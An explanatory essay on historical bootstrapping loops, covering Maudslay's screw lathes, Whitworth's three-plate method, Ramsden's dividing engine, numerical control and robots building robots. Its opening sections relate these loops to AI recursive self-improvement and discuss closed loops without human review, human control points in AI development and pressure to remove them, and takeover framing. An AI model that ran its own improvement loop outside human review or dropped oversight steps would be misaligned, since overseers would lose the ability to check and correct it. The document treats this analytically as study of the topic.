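# Which historical technology bootstrapping loops closed, and where humans remained essential

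## What is a bootstrapping loop, and when does it count as closed?

In a bootstrapping loop, a tool helps make the next, usually better, tool of the same kind. Toolmakers cut the screws for new lathes on old lathes. Programmers use one compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) to produce its successor, and engineers design computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips. AI companies now use AI systems to develop further AI systems, which raises the practical question of how much of such a loop can run without people.

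A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal cylinder while a cutting tool slides along it and leaves a spiral groove. The groove makes a usable screw only if the tool advances by the same distance at every turn. A long screw inside the lathe, called the guide screw or lead screw, keeps the advance even. Gears turn it together with the cylinder, and it pulls the tool along. The Science Museum Group's *Sample screw from the model of the screw-cutting lathe* describes such a machine by the English engineer Henry Maudslay, dating from between 1800 and 1820. A labourer turned the cylinder using a capstan wheel, and a machinist set the depth of the cut with a handwheel.

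If the gears are equal, the new screw is a copy of the guide screw. A toolmaker can build that copy into a second lathe, where it becomes the guide for a third screw, and so on. But the copy inherits faults. If the guide screw is slightly coarse, the new thread is too, and somebody has to compare the screw with something outside the lathe to find the error. In *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, part of a nineteenth-century handbook on turning, Holtzapffel describes a brass screw about seven feet long that differed from standard measure by less than a sixteenth of an inch.

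That outside measure is a reference standard, which people or machines use to judge the tool's output. Examples include a length standard, a flat plate and a suite of tests for a program. A specification states the requirements a product must meet, for instance that a screw must have ten threads per inch, and a reference standard lets someone check whether the screw meets them.

The loop also needs a first screw, which a lathe cannot make by copying an earlier one. In *On Originating Screws*, Holtzapffel supposes that the earliest makers glued a sloping piece of paper around an iron cylinder, cut through the line with a knife or a thin file, and widened the groove by hand.

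### Reproducing, improving, and running without people

The claim that a technology "makes itself" could mean several things. Self-reproduction means that a tool makes another tool as good as itself. Self-improvement means that a tool makes a better tool of its own kind. In a closed loop, no person carries out any step of a full cycle. It's easy to infer each of these from the one before, but the inference is wrong each time.

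A lathe that copied its guide screw perfectly would reproduce the screw forever without improving it. A loop can likewise be closed without producing better machines. The mathematician John von Neumann sketched a machine that sits in a sea of spare parts and reads instructions from a tape. It picks up parts, tests whether each is the right one, joins them into a duplicate of itself, copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The loop is closed because no person acts anywhere in the cycle, but the thousandth machine is no better than the first. Von Neumann gave a formal demonstration only for a more abstract version, on a grid of cells. His sketch is a counterexample to "necessary degeneracy", the objection that machines can only make machines less complex than themselves, just as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982)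 recount this objection in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study. According to them, von Neumann left largely untouched the question of whether a line of machines could become successively better.

The bootstrapping loop in chip design produces better chips but isn't closed. In Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, the software engineer Ramez Naam describes how the loop works at Intel. Faster chips make the company's design computers more powerful, so those computers can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work on the next chip. Even so, many hundreds of people work on every design.

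Whether a tool counts as copying itself also depends on how much of the copy it makes. The NASA team considered a robot that needs only to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. This is very easy, because someone else has supplied everything except the fuse. Real cases fall between this and a tool that makes every part of its copy. A lathe can cut the screw for its successor, but it doesn't cast the bed. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reports that RepRap, a 3D printer from a project led at Bath University, copied most of its own printed parts, which a member of the team then assembled.

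Freitas and Gilbreath use "closure" to mean that a manufacturing system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Closure in this sense does not depend on whether people take part. A factory could make all its own parts and still have a full staff, or run without workers and still buy its motors.

### How closed is closed?

AI researchers use the same vocabulary to describe degrees of human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the systems in them by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly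 all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop group.

Their scheme takes the objective as given, as stated in the survey, and this affects which loops count as closed. Suppose a system tests and installs its own changes, but a person picks a new target for it every month. Chen and colleagues would call this loop closed because no human reviews anything, but under the stricter definition it is open because a person still carries out a step of each cycle. If the person had picked one target at the start and had no further part in it, the loop would be closed even under the stricter definition, though it would still serve a human aim.

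A loop can also keep its reference standard after people are removed from it. For example, a system that plays a game against itself needs no human referee, because the rules determine who won. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that one family of models generates the training targets, the evaluators and the evidence, with no independent signal of correctness.

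*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* therefore raises a concern about the missing check. A model can produce any amount of new material, but the material doesn't supply a criterion for telling whether a change is an improvement. The lathe has the same problem when it copies its own faults.

### Six steps

A lathe, a compiler and an AI laboratory have little in common on the surface, so a comparison needs one description that fits them all. One turn of a loop has six steps:

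1. Choose the goal. Someone in the workshop decides that the next screw should be longer, or truer, and that this is worth the trouble.
2. Propose a change. Maudslay, for example, tried turning the guide screw end for end.
3. Build it. The lathe cuts the new screw.
4. Measure it against a standard.
5. Diagnose failures. A measurement may reveal that a screw is too long. Someone still has to work out whether the guide screw, the gears or the slide is to blame.
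6. Approve the result. Someone decides that the screw is good enough to go into the next lathe.

In practice the order is looser, and one person or program often does several steps at once. In AI work, an evaluator is the test, program or person that decides whether a change is an improvement, and it commonly handles both measurement and approval. Chen and colleagues argue that anyone who builds an improvement loop is betting that a signal can replace a human judge. This describes the later steps well but is less apt for the choice of goal. Their survey treats choosing what deserves evaluation as a separate problem that comes before verifying a result. That choice would still have to be made even with a perfect evaluator.

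### Why a person stays

A person may still do a step because machines cannot do it, because a person is cheaper, or because people choose to keep doing it. These cases look alike from the outside.

People had to diagnose errors in Maudslay's workshop because no machine of the time could reason about where an error came from. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues described setting research directions in AI as a roughly similar case.

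The labourer at the capstan wheel is harder to classify. Holtzapffel describes another of Maudslay's lathes that ran on steam power, so machines could evidently turn the work. Presumably muscle was cheaper or handier for some jobs. The relative cost of human labour depends on where the work happens. Freitas and Gilbreath wanted to automate a lunar factory as far as feasible because human workers on the Moon would be expensive and in danger. Both concerns are weaker in a factory in Ohio.

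*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which the designers chose to leave one step to people. The system reviews past work, traces errors to their causes and trains the model automatically. A new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches customers. People control deployment, although software could install the new version without their approval.

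The reason people still do a step affects when they will stop doing it. If no machine can do the step, they stop when a capable one arrives, and if the machine is too expensive, they stop when its price falls. A step that people keep by choice can outlast both changes, but only while someone is willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it. People can also lose track of the reason. A laboratory may think it keeps human reviewers as a safeguard when it keeps them because the automatic reviewer is bad, and discover this only when a good one becomes available.

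### Bottlenecks and control points

A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole process. A control point is a step where people can inspect, redirect or stop the process. Because human steps are often slow, a control point is often also a bottleneck, but it doesn't have to be.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months and that building a new chip factory takes years. Everything that depends on the new model or factory has to wait, whether or not anyone makes a decision in the meantime. A training run becomes a control point only if somebody looks at intermediate results and has the authority to halt it.

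Suppose that training takes 90 days and a release review takes two. The review is a human control point, and removing it would shorten the cycle by only about 2 percent. If training took a single day, the same two-day review would be the slowest step, and the pressure to drop it would be much greater.

### Good and Engelbart

People had the idea of machines that design their successors before any machine could try it. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could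 design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same, and in the strict sense they do it without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the process could run through an arrangement of AI agents, researchers, automated evaluators and computers, and need not be one AI rewriting itself. Any claim about it therefore has to specify how much people do, and where. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a further condition, that the system must increase its ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

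Good's argument covers the intellectual steps of the loop, but building and measuring also take factories, materials and time, however skilled the designer is. Naam objects that Intel has long had a feedback loop between its products and its own abilities, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. This shows that a loop can feed on its own output without growing ever faster. It is weaker evidence against Good, because his argument concerns a machine that has taken over the designers' work, while Intel's loop depended on hundreds of human designers. Vinding answers that without the limit set by human designers, other limits, such as hardware production and energy, would soon constrain the loop.

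Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had meanwhile proposed a loop that deliberately included people. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for using computers to make people better at complex problems. It recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because a program can be rigorously tested by whether it works, and partly because the researchers themselves had to program. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own kind of programming and use them in their research, which would let them build the next tools faster. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan. The group could do without elaborate scientific method at first, but it had to be able to recognise an improvement and compare two competing innovations.

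*An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* explains how Engelbart later generalised the strategy. An organisation's A activity is its ordinary work, such as building mousetraps. Its B activity improves how it does that work, and its C activity improves how it goes about improving. Engelbart advised putting effort into C, because better methods there speed up B and also improve C itself. People stay in this loop because their own ability is part of what each turn is supposed to improve.

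## How did inaccurate lathes make accurate screws and flat surfaces?

When a lathe copies its guide screw, the copy has the guide's errors plus a few new ones. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* (Battison, 1966) quotes an 1884 patent in which Charles Vander Woerd, a former superintendent of the Waltham Watch Company, listed some of the causes. The temperature changes during the work, the guide screw and the new rod both bend, and the guide is imperfect to begin with. Vander Woerd's own machine was very simple and copied a master screw, but Battison points out that nobody knows how he made the master.

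A workshop that only copied screws would slowly get worse ones, because each round of copying adds small errors. Suppose each round adds a random error of about a thousandth of an inch. Random errors partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 25 rounds it would still be about five thousandths, on top of any error in the first screw.

Any improvement therefore had to come from something other than the old screw. Sometimes geometry determined the shape without a master to copy. Toolmakers could also average out the errors of several faulty guides, or measure an error and build a device to cancel it.

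### Shapes that come from geometry

Battison compares Maudslay's lathe with a much older one that survives only in drawings from a German manuscript of about 1480. In the older lathe, the guide screw and the workpiece turn together on one axis. The screw also moves lengthwise as it turns, carrying the work past a stationary tool. Every point the tool cuts is therefore the same distance from the axis, so the surface is a cylinder. If the tool is slightly out of place, the cylinder comes out too thick or too thin, but it is still a cylinder.

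Maudslay's lathe turns the work in place and moves the tool along a separate slide. The design does not guarantee that the slide is parallel to the work's axis. If the slide is out by a hundredth of an inch over one foot, a foot-long piece comes out as a slight cone, two hundredths of an inch thicker at one end. Battison concludes that the older lathe can generate a true cylinder, whereas Maudslay's can only transfer the accuracy its builder gave it.

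That point is about the principle and doesn't show how well the old lathe worked. The cutter in the drawing suits wood, not metal. The artist also drew the threads on the guide screw and the work winding in opposite directions, which the mechanism could not have produced. The advantage applies only to the cylinder, because the guide screw still determines the spacing of the thread.

A thread can also come from geometry. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, describe a machine that Maudslay devised around 1800 to make screws without a guide screw. A steel knife, set at an angle, cut a spiral into a turning bar of soft metal, and a second tool deepened the groove. Once Maudslay had a satisfactory screw, he could use it in a lathe to guide the cutting of screws in harder metal.

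The spacing of such a thread depends on the diameter of the bar and the angle of the knife:

advance per turn = π × diameter × tan(angle)

For ten threads per inch on a one-inch bar, the knife has to lean by about 1.8 degrees. A steady angle gives an evenly spaced thread, but an error of a hundredth of a degree changes the spacing by about half a percent, which adds up to nearly half an inch over seven feet. So somebody still had to measure the spacing.

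### Averaging the errors

According to Holtzapffel, Maudslay next tried turning the guide screw end for end and using different parts of it in succession. If a guide is coarse at its left end, reversing it puts the coarse stretch at the right end of the copy. This doesn't remove the fault, but it gives the toolmaker two screws with faults in different places, which averaging requires.

Maudslay also averaged the errors of two guide screws mechanically. He linked the screws with three equal wheels, so that they turned at the same rate, and joined their nuts with a bar whose centre moved the tool. If one nut was four thousandths of an inch ahead of its proper place and the other was two thousandths behind, the tool was one thousandth ahead. When the two screws' errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 30 percent.

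The yoke does not correct errors that both guides share. If both are too coarse by one part in a thousand, their average is too. The guides could easily share an error like this if one was copied from the other.

Maudslay also used hardened screws to make dies, which are cutting tools that fit around a thread. He ran the dies over other screws to even out small faults. A die spans several threads, so it presumably wore down any thread that was out of line with its neighbours. This method too made the thread more regular without showing whether it had the right length.

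### Measuring the error and cancelling it

Maudslay needed a reference standard for length. Measured against it, his seven-foot brass screw was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or less than one part in 1,344.

Holtzapffel rounds this up to one part in 1,000 and asks how a toolmaker could remove it. Changing the gears between the guide and the new screw would take one wheel with 1,000 teeth and another with 999. He thought the real error was nearer one part in 2,000, which would require 2,000 teeth and 1,999. (Four small wheels would in fact give the first ratio exactly, since 27 × 37 = 999 and 25 × 40 = 1,000. But gears bring in errors of their own, as Battison notes.)

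Maudslay solved this by giving the tool a small extra movement. The guide screw pulled a slide along the lathe, and the slide carried a bent lever with one arm ten times as long as the other. The end of the long arm ran along a straight bar beside the lathe, and the short arm moved the tool. When the bar was parallel to the tool's path, the lever did not pivot and the lathe made an exact copy of the guide screw. If the bar was set one inch out of parallel over the whole length, the end of the long arm shifted by an inch and the tool by a tenth of an inch.

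The lever reduces the bar's offset tenfold, so the bar has to be five eighths of an inch out of parallel to cancel a sixteenth. The guide then carries the slide 84 1/16 inches while the lever pulls the tool back by 1/16 inch, and the new screw is 84 inches long. For the same reason, a mistake of a hundredth of an inch in placing the bar changes the screw by only a thousandth.

With this arrangement, a faulty guide screw could produce a better screw. Maudslay, who proposed the device, needed the guide measured against the standard to know how far to tilt the bar. The lathe could then apply the same correction to every screw it cut, without anyone measuring the guide again. More than a century later, a 1933 patent by Carl Olson described a similar tilted bar that modified the movement from a master screw, but its purpose was to cut several different spacings with one master.

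A straight bar spreads its correction evenly along the screw, so it can shorten a screw that is uniformly coarse but can't repair one that is coarse in one place and fine in another. If the two faults cancel over the full length, a check of total length doesn't reveal them.

### Two screws that agreed

Maudslay's friend Barton worked on the same problem using a chain or flexible band instead of a guide screw. The band wound around a drum and pulled the tool along. He could adjust the length of the screw by slightly reducing the drum's diameter. But the band stretched, and it stretched most when the longest piece of it was off the drum.

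Each man made a 15-inch screw with the same thread spacing. When they laid the two side by side, the threads matched along the whole length, and both men took the screws to be perfect.

In 1810 the screws went to Edward Troughton, whom *John and Edward Troughton, mathematical instrument makers* calls England's foremost maker of such instruments at the time. Troughton used two powerful microscopes with cross wires, of the kind astronomers used to read their instruments' scales. He used the pair like fine compasses, to compare the length of 20, 50 or 100 threads in one part of a screw with the length of the same number elsewhere. Holtzapffel reports that the screws were "full of all kinds of errors". They were coarser in some places than in others, and some threads were "drunk", meaning that their angle wavered.

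The agreement between Maudslay's and Barton's screws was weak evidence that they were accurate. Two products of the same method can share the same faults. Maudslay and Barton used different methods, but Barton often visited Maudslay's works, so some common source of error is possible. More likely, the comparison was too crude, since two people looking at two threads can't see differences that only a microscope shows. Agreement would have been strong evidence only if the methods had no errors in common and the comparison was fine enough to expose the errors they did have.

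Troughton's test also missed one kind of error. He compared each screw with itself, so he needed no standard inch, but a screw that was too coarse by the same amount everywhere would have passed. Comparing a screw with a length standard catches that error but misses unevenness, so a toolmaker needs both tests.

An outsider with better instruments had now taken over the measuring, but Maudslay and Barton still had to find the causes of the errors and correct them. According to Holtzapffel, the result sent both men back to work, and they eventually succeeded. Cantrell and Cookson describe one of Maudslay's finest screws, made for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments. It was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch. Its nut was a foot long and gripped 600 threads at once, so a fault in any one thread would have had little effect on the nut's movement.

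Maudslay also built a good screw, itself a product of the loop, into a device for measuring later products. The screw had 100 threads to the inch, so one turn moved the jaws by a hundredth of an inch, and the scales could show a ten-thousandth. His workshop used the device to settle every dispute about dimensions, which earned it the name "Lord Chancellor", after the head of the English courts.

### Three plates

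A lathe transfers the straightness of its slide to the workpiece, so the slide must be straight. To make a straight slide, a toolmaker needs a flat surface to check it against, and someone had to make the first flat surface without another to copy.

Joseph Whitworth worked for Maudslay in the 1820s and later became a leading maker of machine tools. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints his account of how he made flat surfaces. He planed two surfaces as accurately as he could, spread a thin coat of colour on one and rubbed the other over it. The colour would have spread evenly if both had been flat, but it appeared in spots and patches, which marked the high places. He scraped those down and tried again, and the two surfaces gradually came to fit each other.

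A good fit doesn't prove that either plate is flat, because one may bulge and the other may have a matching hollow. Whitworth therefore used a third plate. Holtzapffel gives the sequence for three straight-edges, and it works the same way for plates:

1. Work A and B until they fit.
2. Fit C to A, changing only C. C now has the same shape as B.
3. Put B and C together. If both bulge, they touch in the middle and leave gaps at the edges.
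4. Take roughly equal amounts off B and C until they fit.
5. Fit A to B, and then try A against C. If they fit, all three are true. If they don't, repeat the sequence.

A little algebra shows why the third plate makes the difference. Let *a* be the height of the bulge in the middle of plate A, with a negative number for a hollow, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. Plates A and B fit when the bulge of one fills the hollow of the other, so that *a* + *b* = 0. Any bulge with a matching hollow satisfies this. With three plates there are three conditions:

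*a* + *b* = 0

*a* + *c* = 0

*b* + *c* = 0

The first two equations give *b* = *c* = −*a*. Substituting this into the third gives −2*a* = 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero.

The procedure also works even when the worker is imprecise. Suppose A has a hollow of 10 units and B a matching bulge of 10. Fitting C to A gives C a bulge of 10 as well, so B and C are now mismatched by 20. Taking exactly 10 off each would make both flat. Suppose the worker instead takes 12 off B and 8 off C, leaving B with a hollow of 2 and C with a bulge of 2. They fit each other, but when the worker fits A to B, A gets a bulge of 2 and no longer fits C. The error has fallen from 10 units to 2, and another round will reduce it again.

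A fixed point is a state that another pass through the loop leaves unchanged. With two plates, any bulge on one that matches a hollow in the other is a fixed point, so the worker can stop there believing the job is done. Using three plates eliminates this kind of curvature.

Comparing three plates in pairs can miss twist, in which two opposite corners of a square plate are slightly high and the other two slightly low. The height at any point can be written as *t* × *x* × *y*, where *x* and *y* are distances from the centre along the two sides and *t* is the amount of twist. When a worker lays an identical plate face down on the first, with the sides lined up, its high corners meet the first plate's low corners and the two fit perfectly. Three plates with the same twist therefore pass all three comparisons. To find the fault, the worker gives one plate a quarter turn, so that high corners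 meet high corners and the plates rock. A half turn wouldn't help, because high corners would meet low corners again. CircuitousRoot, a website on old workshop methods, warns against the popular explanation that plates must be flat if two of them match a third, and refers readers to Wayne Moore's *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970) for a better one.

Holtzapffel's instructions for plates don't mention quarter turns, but they include another check that can catch a twist. The worker lays a good straight-edge along the plate, across it and diagonally. On a twisted plate, a straight-edge parallel to either side shows nothing wrong, but the surface rises in the middle along one diagonal and dips along the other.

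A plate on four feet can bend when the bench under it is uneven, whereas three supports always carry it in the same way. According to the Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate*, in Glasgow in 1840 Whitworth showed a ribbed cast-iron plate that rested on three bearing faces.

The three-plate method needs no flat plate from outside the workshop, because the reference standard comes from comparing the three plates with one another. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, said there was ["only one way" of originating a true plane], which was to make three at once. It added that any of the three could then be used to make more plates.

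According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, that claim holds only up to the accuracy of the colour test, since a worker can't scrape away an error that the colour doesn't show.

Once a workshop has a good set of plates, Holtzapffel advises setting one aside and using it only to make or correct others, because copying a standard is much less trouble than originating one. The workshop is then copying again, so faults in the reference plate can pass to the others.

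People carried out every step of this loop. The colour marked the high spots, but a worker had to read the marks, judge how much metal to remove and notice when a round of scraping had made the surface worse. Machine builders still finish some of the best slides by hand scraping.

### Maudslay or Whitworth?

James Nasmyth, another engineer who trained under Maudslay, credited him with the three-plate method in his 1883 autobiography. In Nasmyth's account, Maudslay's workshop made plates three at a time, rubbed them against each other and removed the remaining high spots with steel scrapers. Whitworth had described a very similar method as his own at the Glasgow meeting in 1840.

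Nasmyth was poorly placed to know whether Maudslay or Whitworth came first. He joined Maudslay in 1829, the year after Whitworth left, so he could have seen Whitworth's improvements in use. He was also writing more than forty years after the Glasgow meeting, about a rival he generally avoided mentioning. The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* nevertheless describes Whitworth as "following Maudslay" in matching three plates.

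Whitworth's account may also be biased, because he was judging his own work. He said that earlier makers planed their surfaces and then ground them, and that the results "were never true". He first replaced grinding with scraping, which was an improvement because grinding is hard to control, while a scraper removes metal only where the worker applies it. But according to an 1887 obituary in *Engineering*, which Grace's Guide also reprints, other people had suggested the true plane before him.

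In his chapter on Maudslay in Cantrell and Cookson's book, John Cantrell concludes that Maudslay understood the importance of flat surfaces but that Whitworth soon surpassed his accuracy. He suggests that Maudslay may have set Whitworth the problem. It seems fairest to credit Maudslay with making flat plates part of ordinary workshop practice, and Whitworth with making them much more accurate and telling the profession how to do it. It is unknown which of them first used a third plate.

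### Ramsden's circle

Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, had combined geometry, averaging and correction a generation before Maudslay. Navigators measured angles with sextants, which needed a scale of fine, evenly spaced lines along an arc. Ramsden's *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments* (1777) explained how he built a machine to space these lines.

The machine had a horizontal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth around its edge. A screw engaged the teeth, and each turn moved the wheel by one tooth. Since 2,160 is 6 × 360, six turns moved it one degree. A dial on the screw divided each turn into 60 parts of ten arc seconds each (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree). The operator fixed a sextant to the wheel, then turned the screw by the right amount before cutting each line.

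The difficulty was spacing the 2,160 teeth evenly without already having such a machine. A circle is easier to divide accurately than a straight line because its parts must add up to 360 degrees. If someone steps around it with compasses in five equal steps and ends one degree past the start, each step is a fifth of a degree too long. They can then correct the step without an outside standard of angle.

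*Ramsden's Machine*, an encyclopaedia entry of 1797 that reprints his description, explains how Ramsden divided a circle on the wheel by hand. He divided it into five parts, divided each of those into three, and then halved the results four times, making 240 parts with room for nine teeth each. He worried about the divisions into five and three, which are harder than halving, so he drew a second circle and divided it by halving alone. If both circles were divided accurately, their marks would coincide at every 135th tooth, or 16 places around the wheel. He checked them through a lens and found no noticeable difference.

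This agreement was better evidence than the agreement between Maudslay's and Barton's screws, because a mistake in dividing by five would have affected only one circle, and because Ramsden was looking through a lens. The check still couldn't reveal a fault common to both circles, such as a shared centre slightly off the wheel's axis.

He then pressed a notched steel screw against the edge of the wheel and turned it nine times to mark nine teeth. He released the screw and set the wheel to the next hand-made mark before continuing, so that errors couldn't build up around the circle. If the wheel was too large by one tooth, or 600 arc seconds, that error was spread over 240 parts, leaving only 2.5 arc seconds at each mark.

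After three circuits of this, Ramsden let the screw run continuously, about 300 times around the wheel. It cut several teeth at once, always in a different group, which gradually evened out the differences between neighbours. He believed this made the teeth perfectly equal, but the finished machine's claimed error was less than one arc second, according to Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden*. His first machine, from about 1766, had errors of up to three arc seconds.

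The screw also needed correcting. To match the wheel, its thread had to be about one percent coarser than that of the guide screw on Ramsden's lathe. He connected the two screws with gears of 198 and 200 teeth, so that the guide screw turned 200 times while the new screw turned 198. A one percent adjustment was easy to make with gears, unlike the much smaller one that Maudslay later needed.

When Ramsden built another machine for dividing straight scales, he no longer had a circle to check against, so he had to bring in a length from outside. According to Grace's Guide, he put two dots exactly five inches apart on the tool slide of the lathe that cut the new machine's screw, and watched them through a microscope. A steel band pulled the slide, and he turned down the hub that wound the band, a little at a time, until 600 turns of the driving screw moved the slide exactly five inches.

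Ramsden designed the circular engine, divided the circles, and checked and corrected them. Operating the finished engine took much less skill. A pedal advanced the wheel by a fixed amount, and dividing a sextant took about half an hour. According to Museo Galileo, even an unskilled worker could do it accurately.

Few craftsmen had the skill and patience to build another engine like Ramsden's, even with his detailed instructions. The Commissioners of Longitude, who rewarded advances in navigation for the British government, paid him £615 on condition that he publish his method and teach it to as many as ten other makers. Some makers succeeded, including Edward Troughton's brother John, who built an engine in 1778.

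## Can machine tools and factories now reproduce themselves without people?

Machine tools and factories cannot yet reproduce themselves entirely without people. At one Japanese manufacturer, robots assemble other robots, and machine tools cut the parts unattended through nights and weekends. But people still design the robots and help assemble other machines that the factories need. No factory makes every part of itself.

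By the mid-nineteenth century, firms in Britain and the United States were using lathes, planers and milling machines to build more of these machines for sale. Skilled machinists set up the machines, guided the cuts and fitted the parts together. They also improved the designs, often to solve a customer's problem.

During the American Civil War, the Providence Tool Company needed twist drills to make muskets, and workers had to file the spiral groove of each drill by hand. Joseph Brown, of the nearby firm Brown & Sharpe, designed the universal milling machine to cut the grooves and sold the first one in 1862. It could also cut gears and many other shapes, so makers of sewing machines, locks and machine tools bought it too. These customers sold unrelated products but had to cut metal in similar ways, so a solution for one often suited the others.

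Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) examined the industry when economists were finding that technical change had raised American incomes far more than extra labour and capital had. Thomson's *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* adds that many types of firms invented, made and sold machine tools between 1820 and 1930. Machines did much of the building, but people in all these firms chose the goals, proposed the changes and worked out why things failed.

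### Numerical control and record-playback

On a manual milling machine, a machinist reads the drawing and turns handwheels to move the metal under the cutter. After the Second World War, engineers looked for ways to store these movements so that a workshop could change products by changing programs. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they considered several methods, including record-playback and numerical control.

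With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it replayed to make more parts. With numerical control, nobody has to make the first part by hand. A programmer works out from the drawing where the tool should go and stores the positions as numbers, originally as holes in a paper tape. A controller reads the numbers and drives motors that move the tool, while sensors measure the tool's position so that the controller can correct it. Engineers at MIT, working for the US Air Force, demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

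Record-playback copies the machinist's slips along with the skill, just as cutting a screw from a guide screw copies the guide's errors. Numerical control starts from the part's specification, which helps most with shapes that are hard to cut by hand, such as curved aircraft parts. But the numbers include nothing about a worn cutter or a vibrating workpiece unless somebody thinks of it beforehand.

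Preparing the numbers was also a lot of work. Suppose the machine has to cut around a disc with a radius of one inch, moving in short straight steps. Each step cuts slightly inside the true circle, and the largest error is

error = radius × (1 − cos(angle / 2))

where the angle is the part of the circle that the step covers. To keep the error below a thousandth of an inch, a step can cover about 5.1 degrees, so the full circle takes 71 steps. Somebody has to calculate all 71 positions, allow for the width of the cutter and choose a safe cutting speed. Computers later took over most of the calculation.

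The historian David Noble argued that technical merit doesn't fully explain why numerical control won. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he claims that managers rejected equally promising methods because those methods left control of production with skilled workers. General Electric, which developed a record-playback system, went through the largest strike in its history in 1946. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble argues that managers considered record-playback defective because they still needed machinists to make the recordings. Numerical control let them move the planning into an office. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed large shops in the late 1960s and found that planning had moved there.

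Noble also argues that numerical control did not win fairly. The military spent $62 million just to develop it. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. The developers assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't know how much skill the machinists contributed.

There are good objections to this. Record-playback could only reproduce a part that a machinist had already made, and Noble accepts that it had technical shortcomings at first. Kuttner, president of a Michigan tool and die firm, wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that large bureaucratic companies owned fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines. He said most belonged to job shops, often small firms that make parts to order, where the machines could add flexibility. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, wrote in the same magazine that he admired its history but was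 not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

Kuttner's figures describe who ended up using the machines. They count against the claim that numerical control must deskill people, but they are weak evidence of what managers wanted in the 1950s. Norway is a better test of whether the technology itself took control away from machinists. Its labour laws required collaboration over new machines, and machinists at the Kongsberg weapons factory edited the programs themselves. The same equipment could therefore leave quite different amounts of the work to its operator. If Noble is even partly right, managers sometimes automate a step because they don't want workers to control it, even when the machine is no cheaper or better.

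### Why builders still scrape by hand

Some builders still scrape the sliding surfaces of new machine tools by hand, much as Whitworth did, although numerically controlled machines can cut metal very accurately. According to Galley Rack's *Hand Scraping*, a person holds the scraper and controls where it cuts, even when it has a motor.

The Japanese machine-tool builder Okuma aims for eight to ten contact spots per square inch when scraping parts by hand, according to its *See Hand Scraping in Action (Video)*. The high spots need to be spread evenly so that the upper part doesn't rock, and the hollows between them hold oil, which keeps metal from rubbing directly on metal when the machine starts. Specialists at Okuma's plants in Japan scrape every day. In a white paper published by Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, the company says they scrape at least six components of each machine. Another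 Japanese builder, Nakamura-Tome, still credited hand scraping for its machines' accuracy in MTDCNC's *Hand scraping* (2023).

Part of the reason is that castings vary. Modern Machine Shop adds that grinding and machining can make the metal flex or expand, and that it may distort later. A worker scrapes the surface by hand after these changes have occurred. Okuma argues that no mechanical process could do the job, because machining depends on predictable outcomes and every component is different.

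That is a good argument against a machine that makes the same strokes every time, but a much weaker one against a machine that measures each surface and chooses its strokes to suit. Nikon has already automated part of the work. Its laser machine measured a surface that an artisan had scraped, then reproduced the shape on a cast-iron plate to within less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Nikon describes this as automating a skill that takes at least ten years to master.

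The laser can certainly remove metal as finely as a scraper. But it had an artisan's finished surface to copy, and builders also scrape to make two particular castings fit and line up. For that, a machine would have to find out where this pair touches and work out which spots to lower. Nikon's demonstration replaces the artisan's hands more convincingly than the artisan's judgement. (Okuma sells scraped machines and Nikon sells laser machines, so neither is a neutral witness.)

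### Robots that build robots

Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that in September 1980 the Japanese robot and machine tool maker FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant would start with 100 supervisory staff. Five years later it would have 200, less than a tenth of the number in an ordinary machine factory with the same output. A Japanese government study in the 1970s had forecast a factory that could reproduce itself and in which ten people would do the work of about 750.

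Freitas and Zachary expected the robot plant to start a loop. Robots would make robots cheaper, and cheaper robots would be worth using for more jobs. The extra sales would pay for more automation, which would lower the price again. This loop could make robots cheaper and more common without making them better.

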